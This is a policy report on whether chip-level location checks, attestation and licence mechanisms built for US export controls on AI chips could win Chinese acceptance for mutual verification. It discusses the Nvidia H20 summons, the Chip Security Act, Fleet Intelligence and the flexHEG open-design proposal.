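# Can open design and neutral certification make export-control chip mechanisms acceptable to rival states?

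## Chip controls, treaty verification and the dispute over origin

A chip mechanism is hardware, firmware or software that reports or restricts an AI chip's location and use. Researchers in the United States have studied these mechanisms mainly as a way to enforce export controls, the laws that ban or require a license for selling a technology abroad, and especially to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Some of them expect the same mechanisms to be used later for mutual verification, in which each party to an AI agreement checks that the others are keeping it.

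China would then have to accept a technology with a denial origin, meaning one first built or proposed to keep something from a rival. Two remedies come up often. The makers could publish an open specification, a design that anyone may examine and implement. They could also seek neutral certification, in which a body that neither rival controls confirms that a product meets its specification. How much either remedy can achieve depends on what the rival state objects to, and observers disagree about that.

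### Why AI chips fall under export controls

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out the security argument for controlling these chips. Broadly capable AI can drive growth and science, but irresponsible actors could use it for mass surveillance, cyberattacks or the design of new biological weapons. Chips are a convenient place to intervene because a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced ones, and because chips, unlike software, have to be physically shipped across borders.

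A second aim of the controls is to keep the United States ahead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls them an indispensable tool for the United States to shape the course of frontier AI. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Preventing misuse and holding back a competitor can produce the same rule, so the rule alone does not show which aim was behind it.

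US chip export rules keep changing. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier chip, as the news site Domino Theory reported. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened access again, including to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

Enforcement is difficult because chips reach customers through many sellers. Nvidia sells some directly, but others go through server builders, a few large distributors and small resellers scattered around the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number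 stickers on dummy servers to stand in for machines already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Much of the interest in chip mechanisms comes from the hope that a secret inside the chip would be harder to copy than a sticker.

### Location checks, attestation and operating licences

Location verification means checking where a chip is, for example from how quickly it answers a signal from a known place. A trusted server at a known address, a "landmark", sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

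distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so it travels 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres from the landmark.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres away, and light needs more than 12 milliseconds for the round trip, so a chip there could not answer within 5 milliseconds. A relay computer next to the landmark would not help a smuggler, because it would still have to fetch the signature from the distant chip. To pass the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a machine near Singapore.

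A fast answer confirms that the chip is near. A slow answer is only a reason to investigate further, because network congestion can delay it and the owner can always do so deliberately, making the chip look farther away than it is. The area in which the chip could be is also large, since a circle with a radius of 750 kilometres covers almost 1.8 million square kilometres. However, signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is usually much closer than the formula allows, and answers to several landmarks narrow the area.

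Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, though no regulator yet uses it for export control. It provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They would use it as a continuous first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

The chip's signature in this test is a simple form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity. In a fuller version, the manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes and signs a digital fingerprint of its firmware. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. According to CNAS, Google already checks chips in its own data centres remotely in roughly this way. With a "trusted execution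 environment", a protected area of the processor, the statement could cover how much computation or which dataset a training run used, without exposing the data.

All of this depends on who holds the signing key, the secret number that authorises a device's software updates or statements. That party can sign new firmware that changes what the chip reports, even after an inspector has examined it.

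Operating licences limit the chip as well as reporting on it. In the CNAS design, a hardened security module on the chip requires a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the licence lapses or the firmware is out of date, the module stops the chip from operating. CNAS says the issuer might refuse renewal if the owner acquired the chip in breach of export rules or if the user refuses a legally required check.

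CNAS stresses that none of this needs secret monitoring or "back doors". A documented licence requirement is indeed not a backdoor, which is a hidden function that gives someone access to, or control over, a device without its owner's consent. But the requirement acts as a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. Publishing the design would show the owner exactly how the switch works without changing who controls it.

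### From export enforcement to an agreement

The same three functions fit both uses.

| Mechanism | In export enforcement | In mutual verification |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | An exporter checks that a chip sold to Singapore has not gone to China | Each party checks that the other's declared chips are at their declared sites |
| Attestation | An auditor checks which chip is replying and that its firmware is genuine | Each party checks that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without seeing the model |
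| Operating licence | The issuer refuses to renew the licence of a smuggled chip | A body that both parties appoint renews licences while both keep the agreement |

CNAS and IAPS both put export enforcement first. In 2024 CNAS named export control as an especially promising near-term application and listed international agreements among later ones, for which on-chip mechanisms could provide a "trustworthy verification platform". Writing for IAPS more than two years later, Avellar and Grunewald call export controls an opportunity to test mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements. The reasoning is that a working agreement would need reliable monitoring, which takes years to develop, and export enforcement creates demand for it now.

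This argument is sound as engineering but incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald set a modest bar for enforcement, counting a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion harder, even if evasion remains possible. But a treaty partner is a state with its own chip laboratories and unlimited physical access to the hardware. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with that access, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Evidence that a location check catches resellers may therefore be of little use to negotiators who need one that holds against a government.

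Export enforcement also tests only half of the trust problem. The verifier in an export case worries that the buyer will cheat, and can make the sale conditional on the check. In an agreement between rivals, the inspected party also worries about what else the device transmits and who can switch it off. Export practice does not oblige the United States to address those worries. For instance, under the IAPS proposal, BIS would accredit the independent auditors. They would be independent of the exporter, but their certification would not be neutral, because an agency of one rival would decide who qualifies.

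CNAS also observes that only a small number of countries would need to coordinate to put these mechanisms into all cutting-edge AI chips, and that governments need not use the features immediately once they are in place. Both points are advantages for an American policymaker, but a Chinese planner could read them as describing a capability that others install without China's agreement and activate when they choose.

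### Two accounts of the suspicion

On one account, rivals are suspicious of these chips because they may contain hidden functions. A buyer cannot see inside a modern processor and has to assume the worst. Chinese regulators raised the possibility of backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, at a time when the proposed US Chip Security Act would have required location checks on exported chips. Supporters of this account argue that such fears have a technical answer. The designers publish the specification, outside experts look for flaws, and a neutral body confirms that randomly selected chips match the design. The flexHEG hardware proposal takes this approach. Some doubt would remain about the quality of the inspection, but engineers on both sides can improve that. The supporters' argument does not depend on the rivals liking each other or forgetting where the device came from, because they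 expect the mechanism to work the same way whoever commissioned it.

The other account holds that the suspicion is about purpose and power. Even if China understood a location check perfectly and found nothing hidden in it, the check would still exist to show an American agency whether a Chinese company had obtained something Washington wanted to deny it. Certifying that the check does this accurately would not reassure China. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises comments by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that come close to this position. Cai favours reciprocal exchange on incident reporting and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Making every rule public would not resolve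 that objection, because it concerns who writes the rules.

Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, supports parts of both accounts. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, "giving export controls a respectable name". Dong argues that when the same terms describe a real risk and help shut out a competitor, it is hard to tell one purpose from the other. Dong still considers verification possible, because Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, and modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong therefore calls for verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

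Dong writes mostly about tests of AI models, so applying the argument to chips is an inference, though the tamper-evident records of model activity that Dong wants would need something very like attestation. The demand for joint design goes further than an open specification, which lets the rival read the design but not decide what goes in it. Dong also rejects one-off certificates, arguing that models change quickly and may behave differently under test. Any certifier would face a similar difficulty with a chip whose firmware receives updates.

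In a May 2026 policy memo, the AI company Anthropic supported tighter export controls, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies and governments on both sides would feel pressure to cut corners on safety. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied that a strategy which publicly presents Chinese progress as the product of illicit extraction and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", as Domino Theory reported. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, by contrast thinks China wants talks to win concessions, so Washington should pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading the controls away for a safety pact.

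### The talks of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test Triolo's warning. The two governments held AI talks in May 2024 and agreed later that year on human control over nuclear weapons, but formal discussion of AI risks then stopped. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart it. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not part of the Beijing talks, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

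In September China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a next round for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. In the White House's account, reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) for Axios, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 10 November Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the topics to include testing advanced models before release and human control of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place,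 and officials had not said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI but said the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In early December, public reports still did not show whether the separate November round of the dialogue had taken place. The two leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

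So tighter denial did not stop the leaders from talking. Triolo's claim, however, was about technical dialogue, and the public record on that is too thin to settle the argument. Chip verification is not among the reported topics.

### Four questions about a mechanism

The two accounts make different predictions. If hidden functions are the obstacle, rivals should come to accept a device once they can inspect it, whatever its origin. They should keep refusing even devices they understand well if the obstacle is purpose and power. States have faced similar choices over encryption, network equipment, nuclear weapon locks and treaty sensors. Those cases can help decide between the predictions, provided that four questions are kept separate.

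An open specification and neutral certification can help most in establishing what the device does, which is a factual question about its circuits and code.

Whoever holds a licence module's signing key controls the module. If an American manufacturer holds the key to one module and a joint commission holds the key to another, different parties control them even if the modules are otherwise identical. A certifier can confirm who holds a key on the day of inspection but cannot transfer it to someone else.

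The same 5-millisecond reply from a chip can support a smuggling prosecution or a treaty declaration. Law and policy determine which purpose it serves, and a government can change that purpose without changing the hardware.

Under export control, only the buyer's chips report, and they report to the seller's side. An agreement could make the duty mutual by requiring American data centres to answer Chinese landmarks as well, and Chinese-made chips to carry the same mechanism. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry. A check confined to American chips would cover less as China bought fewer of them.

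## Nvidia's H20 and the US Chip Security Act, 2025-2026

The H20 is a processor that Nvidia designed for China, with its performance limited to comply with US export rules. In July 2025, Nvidia had just persuaded the US government to lift a ban on selling it there. Congress was considering a law to track exported chips, and Chinese officials began to ask publicly what American chips could already do. Nobody had shown that the H20 contained a tracker or a kill switch, and China relied on American statements about chips in general as evidence.

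### The summons

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and then control the devices by sending them particular signals. The same week, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, in which it said it would explore location checks on advanced chips, with the stated aim of denying computing power to foreign adversaries.

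The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates internet and data security, summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The CAC wrote that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit "relevant supporting materials".

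In its notice, the CAC did not ask for source code or chip designs, and it named no test that would settle the question. The immediate legal threat was mild. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC opened a review of the American memory chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

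Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company blog post, was its fuller public answer. Nvidia compared a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993, as a case where built-in government access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia aimed much of the post at Americans who wanted kill switches. It wrote that product security requires independent validation, but it named no independent body that had examined the H20.

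Neither Nvidia nor the CAC appears to have published what the company submitted, and no technical finding about the chip seems to have become public.

The CAC's reasoning was weak on one point, since a company that could build a tracking function has not necessarily built one. But the American experts were probably right that the technology was feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed an interview in MIT Technology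 Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A Chinese official who read both statements would have some reason to discount the industry's public assurances.

### What the Act would require

A "chip security mechanism" in the bill can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July 2025, gives three examples: auditors could periodically count the chips at the buyer's approved site, a company headquartered in the United States could certify that the chips remained under its secure control, or the chips could answer timed signals from a landmark server. Commerce could accept any other method that establishes location with significant confidence.

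An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip, which should matter to a buyer who fears hidden circuits. The certification option would not help a buyer who wants a neutral certifier, because the certifier qualifies by being American.

The bill's treatment of kill switches changed between May and July 2025. The May version required Commerce to study ways to verify what work a chip was doing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could easily have included disabling them remotely. Commerce would then have had to require whichever mechanisms it judged appropriate. Under a clause in the July redraft, written 16 days before the summons, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted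 area.) Under the same clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require location checks built into the hardware either.

So the drafters had partly answered the fear of remote shutdown before the CAC raised it with Nvidia. But the bill only avoided directing an official to require a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding one, and the draft could still change before Congress voted on it.

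The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version and compares it with the original.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Chips must have mechanisms that verify location before export | A mechanism, which may be a periodic audit, must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion as far as practicable |
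| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due one year after enactment | Due two years after enactment |
| What follows the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Reports to Commerce | Licence holders report credible information about diversion or tampering | A rule must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
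| Central record of chips' locations and users | Optional for Commerce | Optional for Commerce |

Only the reporting duty became stricter, because an unanswered check would itself have to be reported. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, still finds the bill too slow and too easy to evade. Inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first.

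Rehman also wants the central record to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later. But it would lack much of what a treaty would need. The US Commerce Department would hold it, and it would list only chips that had gone abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42-0 on 26 March to advance the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Committee chairman Brian Mast presented the bill as a way to compete rather than as a neutral safeguard, saying "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

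In the summer lawmakers moved to add the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It is now packaged with two other measures. One would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the package needed. On 4 December congressional leaders had yet to release the final text, so it was still unclear whether the kill-switch clause would survive.

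The Chinese government will probably interpret the tracking provision in light of the sales ban alongside it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, described them together as sending China no chips, sending it no chipmaking equipment, and tagging every chip that leaves the United States.

### What location verification can do

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed assessment of these methods in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Any such figure is very uncertain, because researchers must extrapolate from the just over ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed.

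The researchers compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timed signal met all four criteria, and all the others fell short on security.

CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and timed signals. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. CSET expects a modest benefit from location checks. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

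CSET estimates that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). With a single landmark, that accuracy requires a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, so the landmark must be within 20 miles of the chip. Even then, the check cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also cannot show who is using the chip, a serious gap because a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything.

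An export agency can accept most of this because it mainly wants to know whether a chip is in the wrong country. The parties to an AI agreement would want to know whether a chip was in a declared building and what it was doing there. They would need inspectors or attestation in addition to a timed signal, and both are more intrusive. CSET's cost comparison does not cover that use. It counts diverted chips per dollar and leaves out how politically difficult it would be for a government to admit a rival's inspectors.

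### Fleet Intelligence: an open agent and a closed service

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, which allows a partial test of what openness can achieve. Nvidia presented it as an optional service to help data centres avoid breakdowns. Customers would install it themselves, and it could only read data, not change how a chip operated. The company repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

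The service has several parts, and Nvidia has made only some of them open source. A small program called an agent runs on the customer's server and collects data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and the tools it relies on are also open source, including the kit that requests attestations. Customers can save a sample of the output on their own machines to see what the agent collects.

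The data then goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. A second Nvidia service handles attestation and checks each chip's firmware against reference values that Nvidia created. Nvidia describes neither service as open source, and publishing the agent does not make the chip's firmware or circuits open.

A Chinese engineer could read the agent's open code and establish that this program cannot switch off a chip, but could not rule out that something else can. Attestation does not rule this out either, because it only confirms that the firmware is the version Nvidia issued. A chip would pass even if Nvidia had put a backdoor in that version. The feature is also available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and the H20 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation.

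The change in the terms of use was more telling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. More than 100,000 chips were already using it.

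In less than a year, an optional maintenance tool became a condition of doing business that serves American export enforcement. Nvidia did not have to hide anything or give the agent new power over the chip. Someone who audited the code in early 2026 could have confirmed every technical claim and still been wrong about how the software would be used. The requirement is also one-sided, because American neoclouds are exempt. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect, what happens to operators that refuse, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

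Some customers will accept the terms readily. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, says the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. This is a commercial decision by a firm that needs the supply, so it is little guide to how a rival state would decide.

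Fleet Intelligence is weak evidence about whether transparency would satisfy Chinese officials, because they do not appear to have responded to it publicly. Nvidia aimed the software at customers and American regulators, and no outside body certified it.

### Security, domestic chips or bargaining

Beijing may have objected to the H20 because it feared the chip, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, or because it wanted something to trade. An open specification and neutral certification would help address the first motive but do very little about the other two.

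The fear had some basis. Washington was openly discussing location checks, and the original Chip Security Act would have had officials study ways to alter chips after sale, including remotely. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to reach China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices were in the shipments and not, as far as anyone has reported, in the chips' circuits. Still, US agencies had shown that they would covertly tamper with deliveries, and no assurance from Nvidia could rule that out.

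However, the CAC never named a flaw. When lawmakers added the Act to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing complained that American chip curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A certificate showing that the chips had no backdoors would not address that economic objection.

Support for domestic chips explains more of the timing. Shortly before the summons, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as a fourth-rank product whose sale would help hold back Huawei, China's leading chip designer, in its home market. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards. A Chinese official who believed the two secretaries had a reason to discourage purchases even if the H20 was secure. The Ministry of State Security's warning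 is consistent with this motive, since it advised people in sensitive posts to use Chinese chips and operating systems, but an agency worried only about security would give the same advice.

The main reason to think the CAC was bargaining is that it issued a summons, which carries no automatic penalty and which officials can escalate or let lapse as trade talks proceed. The Micron review had led the Chinese government to negotiate directly with Senator Chuck Schumer and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. China and the United States were also holding trade talks in July 2025. Bargaining is therefore a plausible motive, but there is no public evidence that Beijing offered to drop the H20 complaint in exchange for anything.

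### What happened to the H200

China's handling of the H200, the stronger chip that Washington approved for limited sale in January 2026, helps separate these explanations. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by late November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some through, and several large internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000, but it had not approved large-scale imports. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed chips.

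The stockpile is larger than the estimated number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Lack of demand is an unlikely reason for the delay, because Chinese buyers were evidently willing to take American chips from smugglers, who could not guarantee what was inside them. Instead, the government held back the legal supply.

Letting major internet companies install tens of thousands of these chips would have been a strange risk if the authorities had thought the chips might contain a usable kill switch. Rationing makes more sense as industrial policy. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that H200s help Chinese AI companies cover a short-term shortage of computing power, but that the sales do not seem to have changed China's drive to build its own chips. A government that wanted both computing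 power and a domestic chip industry would admit enough H200s for its leading developers and keep the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Security concerns could still determine who may use H200s, with tighter limits for government offices and critical infrastructure than for a shopping platform.

The route H200 chips took to China gave the security argument new grounds. US rules required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, although they are made in Taiwan. The test is meant to show the US government that the chips comply with the export licence, but for the buyer it adds a stop on a rival's territory before delivery. After the reports of hidden trackers, a Chinese security official could easily object to that. How much the routing affected Beijing's decisions is not public.

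A body that both governments accepted could address this worry by testing the chips outside the United States, or by opening a random sample after they arrived in China. Nobody appears to have offered that for the H20 or the H200, so Beijing has never had to say whether a clean result would change its mind. The rationing suggests that a clean result would have little effect on how many American chips China buys. It might matter more for a device that Chinese companies did not have to buy from an American competitor.

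## The flexHEG proposal and what inspection can prove about a chip

If the design of a verification device were public and any chipmaker could build it, a rival state would not have to buy it from an American competitor. The fullest proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small processor that sits beside an AI chip in a protected case and signs statements about how the owner uses the chip. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the study.

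Petrie and colleagues want to use hardware to check whether rival states are complying with limits on AI. States might accept such limits if a third party could inspect their data centres and report only whether each side was complying, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would trust any organisation with that much access. The plan therefore depends on openness, because a state that could not examine the chip would distrust it too.

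### A second processor in a sealed case

The "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so all the chip's data and instructions pass through it. It can record this traffic, encrypt it and sign claims about it. Guarantee processors on many chips can combine their records into one claim. For example, they can show that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

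A case with tamper sensors encloses both processors and their memory. If someone tries to open it, a circuit erases the private key that signs the claims. In a harsher version, the circuit also blows microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The arrangement reduces what a rival has to inspect, because inspectors can concentrate on the guarantee processor and the case. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it can work with AI chips too complicated to examine or too old to have their own security features. In principle, China could put the same device beside Huawei's chips and the United States could put it beside Nvidia's, so that both sides would report.

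Who controls the device is a separate choice. In the mildest version, the owner controls it and produces claims when a treaty partner asks. In a stricter version, the firmware enforces rules on the AI chip, and the power to change those rules could lie with anyone from the owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install a firmware update every three months or disable its AI chip. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down every chip by withholding an update.

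A quorum would prevent one government from doing that alone, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates shared control by several governments as speculative. No prototype exists, and designers have not settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when one government does not respond.

The proposal also has closer ties to export enforcement than its international purpose suggests. Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and companies' wish to protect their models from theft to drive development of the early components. Onni Aarne, who worked on both flexHEG studies cited here, also co-wrote the CNAS study that identified export control as a promising early use of on-chip mechanisms. A Chinese reviewer could reasonably say that the first flexHEG devices would have come from an effort to deny China chips, even if the design were entirely public.

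### Reviewing, redesigning or duplicating

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider three ways to win the trust of states that distrust each other. States could review an existing design, create a new one together, or combine parts from each side so that neither has to trust the other's.

Reviewing an existing design looks cheapest and fastest. Aarne and Petrie are wary of commercial security modules, though, because companies build them for lower stakes, rush them to market and tie them to other proprietary parts. They see more promise in non-profit, open-source projects. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for a "root of trust", the part of a chip that checks the firmware at start-up and secures its keys. Petrie and colleagues recommend designs like these for the guarantee processor.

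Even a careful review may miss a weakness that the designer disguised as an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual EC, a published method for generating random numbers. They think an international review could deal with most such worries if the designers had to justify every choice. But they concede that "sufficiently suspicious states" may accept only a completely new design in the long term.

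A joint project would help because engineers from each side would have to justify their design choices while those choices could still be changed. If the Chinese team could not see why the American team preferred a certain circuit, they could choose another together. Aarne and Petrie consider joint design most important for the tamper-resistant enclosure. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a circuit's logic is correct, but there is no comparable proof that an enclosure will resist every drill, probe and chemical.

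This concession complicates the argument that origin does not matter. Because reviewers cannot find every hidden function, the designer's motives are evidence about what they may have missed. A state could therefore reject an American design purely because it feared a backdoor, without objecting to the device's purpose. Joint design would also give that state a say in what the device does, so if it accepted the new design, observers could not tell whether its main concern had been the backdoor or the purpose.

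Duplication requires less cooperation. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and all data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. To forge a report, one bloc would need a backdoor in its own processor and a matching one in its rival's. Other countries could trust the result if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the added cost could be tolerable, with spending on security rising from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

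The circuit that compares the two outputs would still need protection that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several cases, each made by a different bloc. The locking rule also means that either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer on command. Duplication therefore protects well against a false report but poorly against a kill switch, which is what Chinese regulators asked Nvidia about.

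In a related scheme, each bloc would build the cases that guard the other's chips. An American team would have good reason to build strong cases for Chinese chips because it would worry about Chinese tampering, and a Chinese team would have the same reason to build strong cases for American chips. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing function might let the bloc that built it restrict the other bloc's chips.

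The flexHEG proposal expects that the best approach will be to review existing designs for the firmware and processor logic and to develop the case through a joint project.

### From a published design to a working device

Whichever design the states chose, they would have to confirm that the devices in their data centres matched it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem on the assumption that the chip's designer, manufacturer and user may all be working together to deceive the inspector. This assumption is harsher than the norm in commercial security, which usually relies on at least one of the three being honest.

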